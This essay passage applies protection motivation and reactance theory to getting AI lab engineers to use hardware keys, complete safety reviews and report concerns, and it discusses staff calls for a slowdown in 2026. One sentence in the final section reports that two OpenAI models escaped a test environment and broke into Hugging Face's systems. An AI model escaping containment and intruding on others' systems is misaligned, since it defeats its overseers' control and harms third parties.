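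Dupuis and colleagues also report that fear strengthened people's intentions to follow the advice and led them to create stronger passwords. Their published results don't show either effect. The paper compares the groups' feelings but not their intentions, and participants did not create passwords in the experiment. Within each group, self-efficacy was the best predictor of intention, as in other surveys. Dupuis and colleagues warn that bad feelings from the video could make people avoid security tasks later, but they measured feelings only once, just after it.

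### Whether a severe threat weakens confidence

The evidence that a severe threat weakens faith in the remedy comes mainly from Johnston and Warkentin's *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (2010). They emailed university staff and students a warning about spyware, software that secretly collects information from a computer, and recommended the university's free anti-spyware software. In the main group, 215 people answered the same questions before and after reading the warning.

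| Belief | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.60 | 3.93 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.23 | 3.69 |
| Response efficacy | 3.72 | 4.08 |
| Self-efficacy | 3.54 | 3.75 |

On average, the email strengthened all four beliefs, so it did not damage confidence overall. The evidence of harm came from comparing the people who had read it. Among them, severity had a path coefficient of −0.29 with response efficacy and −0.44 with self-efficacy. (A coefficient of −0.44 means that a person one standard deviation higher on severity would be expected to be 0.44 standard deviations lower on self-efficacy.)

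These coefficients compare different people, so they can't show that seeing spyware as a severe threat reduced anyone's confidence. Someone who finds computers bewildering may think spyware would be a disaster and also doubt they could install the software. Those doubts could even be why spyware seems so serious to them.

The result also failed to replicate. *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (Samtani, Zhu and Yu, 2019) repeated the study of the same title with online workers, 206 of them in the main group. People who saw the threat as more severe had more faith in the remedy (0.32) and in themselves (0.24). Samtani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that online workers are more at ease with technology, so a serious threat makes them surer they can handle it. Average self-efficacy barely changed after the warning, from 3.89 to 3.90.

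Orazi and Pizzetti's online banking study and the survey of Finnish city employees also found positive links between severity and efficacy. A lab therefore has little reason to protect engineers' confidence in a hardware key by playing down a serious threat, unless the threat is described as able to defeat any safeguard.

Social influence predicted intention in both the original spyware study and its replication, with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.31, about as strongly as the efficacy beliefs did. An engineer whose whole team uses hardware keys may need less persuading than one who would be the first to use them.

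### How little phishing training changes

Training should build ability better than a sentence of encouragement does. Many companies send employees fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks, which is called embedded training. Ho and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees and ten fake emails over eight months. Four groups received different lessons after a click, while the control group saw only an error page.

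The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email had a much larger effect, with some emails fooling 1–2% of recipients and others about 30%. A company that sent a hard email in January and an easy one in June could see its failure rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything.

Few people received much training in the first place. In a typical round, about 10% of recipients clicked and so saw a lesson. More than half of all lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than 24% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives

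0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024

so only about 2% of employees finished a lesson in a typical round. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Those who completed more of the static lessons did worse later on.

An earlier trial found signs of backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) covered about 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Half of those who clicked on a fake phishing email saw a voluntary training page. In the group with training, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, against 647 in the group without it. Some may have misread the page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack, in which case the training made them more confident in the company's defences instead of improving their own.

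The same team later ran a smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which training helped slightly, but Ho and colleagues point out that it helped no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing future tests. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. Threats of punishment are still not a good substitute for training, since *Content, Nudges and Incentives* cites earlier evidence that they do more harm than good.

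*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 19,341 employees from 17 fake phishing campaigns at a large American university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

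That increase largely disappeared when the lesson included a call to report suspicious emails, and grew slightly when the lesson marked up the warning signs in the email. This fits the idea that people need an action, not just a description of the danger. But each campaign paired one fake email with one lesson, and the lessons weren't assigned at random. With only 17 pairs, something else about the emails could explain the pattern.

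None of these trials tests protection motivation theory directly, because they recorded clicks but not beliefs. They do show how hard it is to train people to recognise a convincing phishing message every time. That skill matters less once engineers have hardware keys.

### Software teams and secure defaults

Developers describe similar obstacles in their own work. *DASP* draws on interviews with 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies to identify 33 things that could lead developers to adopt secure practices. It sorts them by whether they affect capability, opportunity or motivation. An engineer has the capability to do a security review if they understand the attacks, and the opportunity if they have the time and tools. Motivation includes deliberate plans as well as habits and feelings.

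Of the 28 people interviewed, 27 mentioned the effort of learning or applying security, 26 mentioned awareness of risks, and 25 mentioned developers' confidence in their technical abilities. The counts can't show which factor matters most, since nearly everyone mentioned each one, but they do show that developers see effort as a serious obstacle, even though surveys of security behaviour find that response cost has little effect. One engineer said, "If it's difficult, people will not follow it." Another complained that the company's legal and privacy departments were slow to review a system.

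Several participants described learning by doing. One team enjoyed a day of hacking its own product, and an engineer had learned mainly from colleagues' comments on code. A security specialist recommended that start-ups have outside consultants run a three-day test to find their problems. Such exercises provide the direct experience that Bandura thought builds confidence. But these are participants' own accounts of what helped, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's code became more secure.

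Some companies avoid the need to persuade developers by using secure defaults, which produce the safe outcome unless somebody deliberately changes them. One engineer said that many security details were "abstracted away from development" and built into the company's systems, so developers only had to know the requirements and whom to contact.

A default can protect many of the people who don't act on a message. In van Bavel's experiment, 64% of the shoppers who saw the coping text still didn't log out, but a store can end every session automatically. In Zou's experiment, 69% of the people who saw the most successful message kept a password that criminals might have. The breached company could have disabled those passwords and required new ones at the next login.

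Defaults are especially valuable when one failure is enough to cause the harm. Suppose 40 engineers can read the production weights, and a message is so persuasive that each has a 95% chance of setting up a key by Friday. If they decide independently, the chance that all 40 do it is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. An attacker who tries every account will therefore probably find one that still accepts a password alone. If the lab switches off password-only logins, it closes that route for everyone, including people who never read the message.

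A default works best when the right action is the same for everyone and a machine can carry it out. It also has to fit the work. In *DASP*, engineers reported that security tools produce false alarms, and if a lab's default blocks harmless code every day, people will learn to look for a way round it. A lab can make the reporting form appear automatically, but a person still has to judge whether a strange test result is dangerous and be willing to report it.

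### Reporting a safety concern

Reporting a concern is a protective action, so the theory's coping beliefs apply to it. Response efficacy is the belief that someone will investigate and act. Self-efficacy includes knowing what counts as a concern and where to send it. Filling in the form may take ten minutes, but the main deterrent is usually fear of retaliation, such as dismissal, a poor performance review or colleagues who stop sharing their work.

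Even reports that carry almost no such risk are rare. In Hydari's data, employees reported only 5.6% of the fake phishing emails, although reporting one accuses nobody inside the university. Many people never opened the emails, so the rate among those who noticed something odd was higher. People who had reported the previous email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Personality or job probably explains some of that difference, but it still suggests that a lab may hear repeatedly from the same few people and should not take everyone else's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

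Fear of retaliation was prominent in an open letter that current and former staff of leading labs published in June 2024. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns about risk, stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not retaliate against people who speak out. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. In terms of protection motivation theory, the ban and the anonymity reduce the harm employees expect from reporting, and the updates give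 them a reason to believe that reporting works.

The law as passed protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data might see a problem but not belong to that group. Other whistleblower laws may protect the engineer, who would have to work out which one applies, and that uncertainty lowers self-efficacy. A lab can remove much of the doubt by promising the same protection to all staff and contractors.

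A rough calculation shows why a shorter form won't do much for someone who fears for their job. Suppose an engineer thinks a report carries a 5% chance of dismissal, followed by six months without work, or about 1,000 working hours. The expected loss is

0.05 × 1,000 = 50 hours

Cutting the form from an hour to ten minutes saves 50 minutes, while reducing the perceived chance of dismissal from 5% to 2% saves an expected 30 hours. People don't usually think about their careers in expected hours, and a loss of reputation may last much longer than six months. But the comparison shows that a lab should reduce the perceived risk of dismissal before it shortens the form.

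The lab's promise not to retaliate may not be enough to reduce that fear, because it comes from the organisation that could retaliate. Evidence of what happened to earlier reporters would be more convincing. A lab could publish how many reports it received, how many led to a change and how many reporters later complained of retaliation, provided the numbers are large enough that individuals can't be identified. Anonymity also offers limited protection when few people know about a problem. If only three people knew about a skipped test and one of them skipped it, that person would have only two colleagues to suspect of reporting it.

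### Three requests to one engineer

Suppose a lab asks one engineer to do three things. The first is to set up a hardware key. The second is to complete a safety review before a large training run, describing what the new model might be able to do, which tests will check for dangerous abilities, and who can stop the run. The third is to report a colleague who skipped one of those tests to meet a deadline. The engineer rates each request from 1 to 7; the ratings are invented for illustration.

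| | Hardware key | Pre-training safety review | Reporting the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response efficacy: would it reduce the danger? | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-efficacy: can I do it? | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Response cost | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Efficacy minus cost | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Main obstacle | One old tool rejects the key | The form is vague, and no review has ever changed a run | Fear for a friendship and a career |
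| Most useful change | Fix the tool, then switch off password-only logins | Give an example and show what reviewers changed | Protect the reporter and explain what counts |

The fourth row adds the two kinds of efficacy and subtracts the cost, as the additive form of the theory would if all three had equal weight. A stronger warning might add two points of perceived threat to the reporting request, and with the same weight the total would rise from 2 to 4. Suppose the lab instead explains exactly which shortcuts to report and gives protection that the engineer believes in. If self-efficacy rises from 3 to 5 and cost falls from 6 to 3, the total becomes

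5 + 5 − 3 = 7

without any increase in fear. The real weights are unknown, so the totals are only a rough way to compare the requests. The separate ratings are more useful for deciding what to change.

For the hardware key, a short message announcing the change is enough, because the default can get people to use it. The safety review needs more than instructions. An engineer who has completed five reviews and never heard back has good reason to rate response efficacy low, and telling them that reviews are vital won't change that. If reviewers delayed one run last year to add a test, the lab can describe what they found and what happened next. If reviewers have never changed anything, the lab should give them the authority to do so before asking anyone to take the form more seriously.

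The third request is easier to carry out if the engineer can report that a test is missing rather than report the colleague. Anyone on the team could say, "The results for the final safety test are missing from Tuesday's run," and the colleague can respond by running the test. The lab's software could even send that notice automatically. But if the colleague has invented the results, the engineer will have to accuse the colleague and will need someone outside the team to take the report.

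## Why staff resist: pressure, surveillance and distrust of the sender

Some engineers will put off setting up a hardware key that works and takes five minutes to register, because they resent the order to use it. Others will comply but stop believing what the security team tells them. Neither protection motivation theory nor Witte's model has a variable for pressure or for trust in the sender, so the evidence on pressure and trust comes from other research. Most of it concerns students, local government staff and employees of ordinary companies.

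### How pressure turns into refusal

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. In a review chapter, *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) divide the process into four steps. A person first believes they are free to do something, meaning they know about the option and feel capable of taking it. Someone then threatens or removes that freedom. This arouses reactance, which motivates the person to get the freedom back. They may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or turn against whoever made the rule. The forbidden option also tends to become more attractive. For example, an engineer who sometimes keeps model weights on a laptop may care more about doing so once the security team bans it.

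A boomerang effect occurs when people do the opposite of what a message asks. Rosenberg and colleagues describe American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. They also cite an experiment by Bensley and Wu, in which forceful messages against drinking increased students' drinking more than mild ones did. Forceful messages in such experiments use words like "must" and "should", while mild ones use words like "perhaps" and "maybe".

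Vivid writing may also provoke resistance. *An explication of the reactance processing model* tested messages about exercise or sunscreen on 550 college students, varying how explicit and vivid the messages were and how much they threatened the reader's freedom to choose. Vivid language and language that threatened choice both aroused reactance, but explicit language did not. A lab can therefore tell engineers exactly what it wants them to do without much risk. The result for vividness is harder to reconcile with Schuetz and colleagues' finding that concrete warnings have an advantage. But a warning can be concrete without being dramatic, and a plain account of what an engineer's login gives access to is probably safer than a colourful story about spies.

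Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, discuss research in which people reacted more strongly to a restriction just before it took effect than afterwards. One explanation is that people resist most when they still have some chance of stopping the restriction. A lab that announces a rule without a start date may therefore prolong resistance. It would do better to ask for objections first, make a decision and then set a firm date.

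### Measuring reactance

For decades, researchers inferred reactance from what people did, and Brehm thought that nobody could measure it directly. Dillard and Shen (2005) changed this in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*. They ran two parallel studies, one with messages that promoted flossing and one with messages that urged students to drink less. They compared several ways of combining anger with negative thoughts about the message, and the best was to treat the two as parts of a single state. The full chain runs as follows:

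threat to freedom → anger and negative thoughts → less favourable attitude → weaker intention

Anger and negative thoughts accounted for the whole effect of the threat to freedom on attitudes and intentions, and also for the effect of people's general tendency to resist pressure. A later meta-analysis supported this way of measuring reactance.

The reactance measure is a poor guide to why a lab's staff are annoyed, because later experiments found that weak arguments and personal insults also produce anger and negative thoughts. An engineer who spots a false claim in a security warning may get angry and list three things wrong with it, and so score high on reactance without feeling that anyone has threatened their freedom. A lab therefore needs to ask staff separately whether the message tried to pressure them, as Rosenberg and colleagues recommend, and whether its argument was sound.

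### Why more confidence may not help

An easy, effective remedy can help a frightened engineer. But a resentful engineer is reacting to the security team, so telling them that a security key is easy to use doesn't address their complaint that nobody consulted them.

More confidence could even make the resentment worse. In Brehm's theory, people have to feel capable of doing something before they can resent losing the freedom to do it. An engineer who has built a secure login system at home may resent having to give it up for the lab's key, while a beginner with no alternative to the key has less to lose. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a controlling message provoked the most reactance among people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who had felt uncertain, it provoked no more than a supportive message did. Both points suggest that raising self-efficacy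 for the recommended action may not cure reactance, though neither shows that raising it causes reactance.

Wall and Palvia (2013), in *Control-Related Motivations and Information Security Policy Compliance*, surveyed employees of American local governments. People who disliked complying with others' demands were less inclined to follow security policy, with correlations of about −0.6. But the survey had only 31 usable responses, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.3 to −0.8. Only two of the 31 respondents worked in IT. A follow-up survey of government employees, *Control related motivations and information security policy compliance*, proposes that such traits also influence self-efficacy and response efficacy. If so, dislike of the order may lead some engineers to say that the key doesn't work, and more proof that it works won't change their minds.

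Offering a choice is a more promising remedy. In one experiment reviewed by Rosenberg and colleagues, a cancer-prevention message aroused less reactance when it offered a choice of sunscreen or protective clothing than when it offered only one. A lab could let engineers choose between two approved keys, or between two setup sessions. Another common technique is to end a message by reminding people that they are free to refuse. This would be false for a compulsory key, and engineers would find that out on Friday.

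People also tend to feel more threatened by a message from someone with power over them than by one from a peer, so an email from the head of security may provoke more resistance than the same advice from a teammate. The teammate should be someone who uses the key and thinks it is a good idea. If the head of security recruited someone who privately disagreed, engineers would soon have a reason to distrust them both.

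### New rules, explanations and retaliation

Security researchers have applied reactance theory to workplace rules, mostly through surveys. In *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model*, Lowry and Moody (2015) asked 320 professionals from various industries about a typical memo announcing a new security policy. The results largely supported their model, in which organisational control pushes people to comply and reactance pushes them not to. In an earlier paper on the same model, Lowry and Moody also linked reactance to anger at the organisation. A lab that only counts how many people comply will therefore see only the net effect of control and reactance. If a stern memo raises both control and anger, compliance may go up while engineers become less willing to help the security team with anything it can't enforce.

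Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*, studied a more extreme response, in which employees misuse company computers to retaliate for stricter security rules. They surveyed 553 professionals and accounted for 14 other possible influences. People who felt the new rules restricted their freedom reported more misuse, partly because they trusted their employer less. People who were given a good explanation felt much less restricted and trusted their employer more. The severity, certainty and speed of punishment had no significant effect on misuse.

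Lowry, Posey and colleagues found that explanation was related to misuse only through trust. Feeling restricted was still related to misuse after they accounted for trust. So a lab that explains a needlessly strict rule well may still face some retaliation, and would do better to relax it.

An earlier paper by the same team describes how people decide whether a rule is fair. Posey, Roberts and colleagues (2010), in *How Explanation Adequacy of Security Policy Changes Decreases Organizational Computer Abuse*, use fairness theory, which says that people compare a bad event with what might have happened instead. Suppose a lab stops researchers from reading the code of projects they don't work on. A researcher might ask three questions:

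1. Would I be better off if I could still read it?
2. Could the lab have protected the code in another way, such as by recording who opens it?
3. Should the lab have asked us first?

A rule seems more unfair when it takes something useful away from researchers, and more unfair still when a less restrictive measure might have worked. An explanation can't do much about the loss, because the loss is real. It can address the doubt about alternatives if the lab shows that it tried keeping records and that they failed to stop a leak. If the lab never considered any alternative, a polished explanation won't help for long.

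Posey and colleagues tested these ideas on 397 full-time employees in banking, finance and insurance. Employees who learned of changes in advance thought the explanations were better. Explanations and security training together accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust, and trust for almost a fifth of the variation in self-reported misuse. The latter corresponds to a correlation of about

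−√0.2 ≈ −0.45

That is fairly strong for a survey, but causation could run the other way. Someone who has misused the company's systems has a motive to say that the company didn't deserve their trust.

Research on neutralisation examines excuses of this kind. Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2017), in *Examining employee computer abuse intentions*, consider them alongside punishment and unfairness, both in what people receive and in how the organisation makes decisions. A researcher who feels that a lab's access rules favour senior staff might tell themselves that copying a file only evens things up. That excuse might make it easier to live with a violation that may have begun as reactance.

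Stress can lead to the same violation without any resentment. According to Posey and colleagues, earlier research found that changes to security measures can disrupt daily work, increase stress and lead to more misuse by insiders. An engineer may agree with five new rules and still break one because following all five would take the whole morning. If the engineer says there was no time, the lab can often check whether that is true by timing the procedure.

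### Monitoring and access rules at labs

Monitoring is especially likely to provoke reactance, because it can make people feel watched in everything they do. In *When computer monitoring backfires*, Posey, Bennett and colleagues (2011) argue that monitoring can lead to misuse by making employees feel that their employer has invaded their privacy and treated them unjustly. However, Wall and Palvia point out that Posey and colleagues did not test whether reactance connects monitoring to misuse.

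In 2025, the press reported on monitoring software at xAI and tighter internal access at OpenAI. Reports like these can show that a company has a rule and that some employees dislike it, but not how many dislike it or whether anyone has become less careful as a result. To find out whether a rule has made staff less careful, a lab would have to compare their behaviour before and after the change, ideally with a group that the change hadn't reached yet.

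Limits on access may also reduce the number of reports the security team receives, because researchers who can no longer read each other's code will find fewer of each other's mistakes. A manager could mistake this drop for resistance.

### Does fear work on employees?

Renaud (2020), in *Why Companies Should Stop Scaring Employees About Cybersecurity*, goes further than most researchers and writes that "fear doesn't work" as a way to keep employees vigilant. Renaud accepts that fear can prompt a single action, such as installing antivirus software, but argues that over time it turns into anxiety, which makes people think less clearly, or into resentment at bosses who don't trust them. Renaud describes a British organisation that fined employees up to half their salary for opening attachments in test phishing emails, and a company that posted photos of people who fell for a phishing message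 on the communal fridge.

The research behind the article is less conclusive. Renaud cites the 2019 review with Dupuis for the claim about long-term effects. But in that review, Renaud and Dupuis say it is an open question whether fear leads people to adopt lasting security habits, and that there isn't enough evidence to judge the harm. Their clearest examples of fear-based programmes that backfired involved teenagers. Organisers took some to meet prison inmates and gave others dolls to show them how hard it is to look after a baby.

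The article also draws on a survey of 400 people, whom a chart calls "workers". *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals* (Dupuis and Renaud, 2020) explains that they were Americans on a crowdsourcing site, paid $1.50 to answer questions about how such messages made them feel. About 43% said the messages made them uneasy, 41% disliked them, and 19% found them motivating. Renaud notes that only about a fifth called the messages necessary and concludes that people "reject the entire message". This doesn't follow, because the survey didn't record what anyone did, and people can dislike a warning, consider it unnecessary and still change their password.

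Dupuis and Renaud also questioned 11 heads of security. Six opposed fear appeals, four accepted them and one gave no opinion. None rated frightening messages above 4 out of 7 for effectiveness. One of the 11 described a campaign that included reports on employees' undesirable behaviour. The number of reports fell to almost nothing, but the campaign left "deep distrust and resentment" of the security department, even among colleagues it hadn't named. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a campaign can succeed by its own measure and still do damage. The campaign also exposed people in front of others, so fear of hackers may have had little to do with the resentment.

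Other results contradict the claim that fear doesn't work. Dupuis and colleagues cite an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, who warned people about reusing a password while they were typing it. Of those who saw the warning, 88% created a unique password, compared with 4% of those who didn't. The timing of the warning may explain much of its success. In the experiments pooled by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals had a smaller effect on repeated behaviour than on single actions, but the effect was still positive. Renaud is therefore right to doubt that fear will keep people vigilant, but the evidence doesn't support telling a lab that fear never works on employees.

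The video experiment by Dupuis and colleagues gives some support to the worry about resentment. The threat video made people slightly more hostile than the control video did, but the version that added advice had no clear effect on hostility. A single message that includes useful advice may cause little anger, but the experiment did not test a monthly series of messages.

### Fear compared with a sense of ownership

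Stewardship theory offers an alternative to fear. According to the theory, employees protect an organisation's data when they feel responsible for it as if it were their own. Robert Crossler of Washington State University and colleagues compared it with protection motivation theory in a survey about an imaginary employee, Terry, who copies sales data to a USB drive, stays logged in to save time, and shares a password to help a colleague. Respondents said whether they would do the same, and answered questions about fear and their ties to the organisation.

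According to IT Brew's *A helpful security motivator*, fear was the strongest predictor of whether people would follow the policy. Feeling connected to the organisation helped less, but it also strengthened the effect of the factors from protection motivation theory. Crossler recommended using both approaches.

The accounts differ on who took part. IT Brew describes 365 IT professionals, while Washington State University's *Carrot or Stick?* describes 339 people at companies with security policies. Route Fifty's *What motivates remote workers to protect IT assets?* (2023) adds that fear worked best for people whose jobs had nothing to do with IT security, which would be odd if the sample included only IT professionals. The university's description is therefore more plausible, and the result may be weak evidence about engineers.

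The survey also asked about fear without frightening anyone. For example, it asked how worried people would be about losing the organisation's data if they did what Terry did. Someone who treats the data as their own would worry about losing it, so part of what the researchers counted as fear may be stewardship. The university's article adds to the confusion by saying that the fear-based approach often uses surveillance, which isn't part of protection motivation theory. A lab that added surveillance to a warning could provoke reactance that the warning alone would not have provoked.

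### When staff doubt the sender's motives

Staff may also reject a warning because they think the sender gains from it. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned about AI systems that could design their successors with little human help. Both companies had just filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. An AFP report, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, collected critics' reactions. The academic Gary Marcus said the companies' talk of a possible slowdown looked like marketing ahead of a share sale. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. None of the critics quoted worked at either company, so the report doesn't show whether staff share this suspicion.

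Suspicion can be a sensible response to a sender with mixed motives. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, which gives odds of 0.25. They believe that their lab would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention and investment. After the warning, the odds are

0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375

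or a probability of about 27%. If the researcher thought the lab would give a false alarm only 10% of the time, the odds would rise to

0.25 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 2.25

or about 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two calm, well-informed people can draw very different conclusions from the same warning. Stronger language won't help if the researcher thinks the lab would use it either way. Test results that outsiders have checked would help more, and so would a costly decision that a lab would be unlikely to make for publicity.

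Posey and colleagues argue that explanations can do harm when an organisation's actions don't match its words. AFP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models about every four to six weeks, and that Anthropic had proposed a pause only if no competitor took advantage of it. Anthropic may have good reasons for that condition, but a researcher it asks to delay an experiment for safety could fairly ask why the company won't delay a launch.

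Social standing may matter as well. The journalist Jasmine Sun has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading labs. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said people in Silicon Valley use "doomer" as an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down, implying that they are pessimistic and opposed to progress. A written summary of the interview calls it the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. Sun expects the label to discourage young people from working on safety.

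These are one reporter's observations, and nobody has measured how often the label "doomer" stops a lab employee from speaking up. A researcher who keeps quiet to avoid the label is giving in to peer pressure, not showing reactance, and the theory would count the loss of status as a response cost. A lab could lower that cost by having respected engineers raise concerns openly, and by asking for a specific test result instead of a declaration of worry about the future.

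Sun also met a few influential people in AI who didn't care whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that they lose it. Sun doubts this view is common inside labs, but for anyone who holds it, a warning about losing control fails at the first step because they don't see that outcome as a harm.

### Reactance or a reasonable objection

Suppose a lab requires engineers to install monitoring software on the laptops they use for work, including personal ones, and several refuse. The table lists things they might say and the most likely cause of each.

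| Remark | Likely cause | What the lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody tells me what to run on my own laptop." | Reactance | Offer a work laptop as an alternative |
| "It records private messages but wouldn't notice someone copying weights." | Objection to the rule | Check the claim and change the software if it is true |
| "You want this so you can decide whom to fire." | Distrust of the sender | Publish who can see the data, and bar its use in performance reviews |
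| "It slows my machine down and I have a deadline." | Response cost or stress | Measure the delay and fix it |
| "I'd rather not think about spies." | Fear | Describe the threat more calmly and make the action easier |

The first engineer may be angry and still have a good point, since software on a personal laptop could expose a family's photos and bank details. The second may have looked for technical flaws only because the order was annoying, but the flaws could still be real. So a lab should check whether an objection is true before asking what motivated it. Renaud describes a common case in which companies ban USB sticks without providing another way to share large files. Employees then email the files, which also puts them at risk. An employee who warned of this beforehand would have been right, even if they sounded irritated.

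Small changes can help identify why engineers object. If they stop objecting once the lab offers a work laptop, the loss of choice or privacy was probably the problem. If they still say that the software can't detect stolen weights, the security team can copy a harmless test file the same size as the weights and see whether the software raises an alarm.

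## When no single employee can remove the danger

A researcher may trust the source of a warning, accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and still see no point in following it. If they drop a dangerous experiment, a colleague may run it, and if their whole lab drops it, a rival may. In protection motivation theory, this is a case of high threat and low response efficacy. Evidence can correct an engineer's mistaken doubt that a hardware key works, but a researcher who thinks one person's restraint would hardly affect the risk of catastrophe may be right.

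How much an employee can reduce the danger by resigning depends on who takes over the work. Suppose a researcher's work brings a dangerous model forward by ten days a year, and a replacement's would bring it forward by nine. Resigning then delays the model by only one day for each year of work. If the researcher was also the only person on the team who insisted on extra safety tests, resigning could increase the danger.

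### Why the theory needs collective efficacy

Rogers built the theory around people who protect themselves. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, and an engineer who sets up a hardware key makes their own account safer. An AI catastrophe could harm even people who had taken every precaution available to them. To judge whether action is worthwhile, they need to consider whether a group acting together can reduce a threat that no member can reduce alone. The theory has no component for this belief, which is called collective efficacy. If a survey included only the question "Would your restraint reduce the risk?", someone who thinks nothing can help would get the same low score as someone who thinks an agreement between labs would work well.

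Even people who believe the group can succeed may not act. A researcher might think that a joint slowdown would reduce the risk and that the labs could agree on one, but that their own support would make no difference. They may then leave the work to others, as many of the researchers Gates interviewed seemed to do. A message that raises confidence in the group can therefore lower an individual's motivation, unless it also explains what that individual adds.

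*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each gains by carrying on, whatever the other does. The labs may instead be in an assurance game, where each would rather slow down if it were sure its rival would too. The invented payoffs below show how good each outcome is for one lab.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: rival slows | Prisoner's dilemma: rival continues | Assurance game: rival slows | Assurance game: rival continues |
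|---|---|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth

3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

so the lab does better by slowing when p is above 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is worth 3p and continuing is worth 3p + 1, which is always more. News that rivals want to slow down could therefore change a lab's decision in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the lab would need a rule that penalises anyone who continues. A larger number of rivals makes assurance harder. If a lab has three rivals and a slowdown works only if all of them join, each would have to seem about 80% likely to do so, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

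### What lab staff said in 2026

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, employees of leading labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also described the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask any lab to slow down.

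More than 1,200 people signed the statement within about a day, but they did not all want the same thing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who signed, later wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the point of the letter. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people would accept a delay to their own project.

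The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatures and comments, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Several comments describe collective efficacy without using the term. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various US and Chinese labs see that the others also think they need to slow down. That would be true in an assurance game. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted any slowdown to be enforceable, so that countries outside it could not gain an advantage, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was more hopeful after the statement, partly because it had attracted so much support. It is unclear whether the statement made lab staff more confident, because nobody appears to have asked them before and after it.

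Of the 1,134 signatories in the saved copy, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's large share may reflect greater concern, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders had also signed, which made signing safer for their employees and may have made not signing awkward. About 24% of all signatories withheld their names, perhaps because some feared for their careers and others valued privacy.

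Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic signatories, was a researcher who resigned on 8 September. In a thread on X, he wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must build the technology first because no one else will act responsibly.

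On Coxon's account, threat appraisal is weak at OpenAI, while Anthropic staff doubt that stopping would achieve anything. A sender who accepted this account would give OpenAI staff more evidence of the danger and Anthropic staff a credible plan for joint action. But the contrast is one person's impression, and Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Concern also seems to have been fairly common at OpenAI, where 330 employees, including the chief scientist, signed the July statement.

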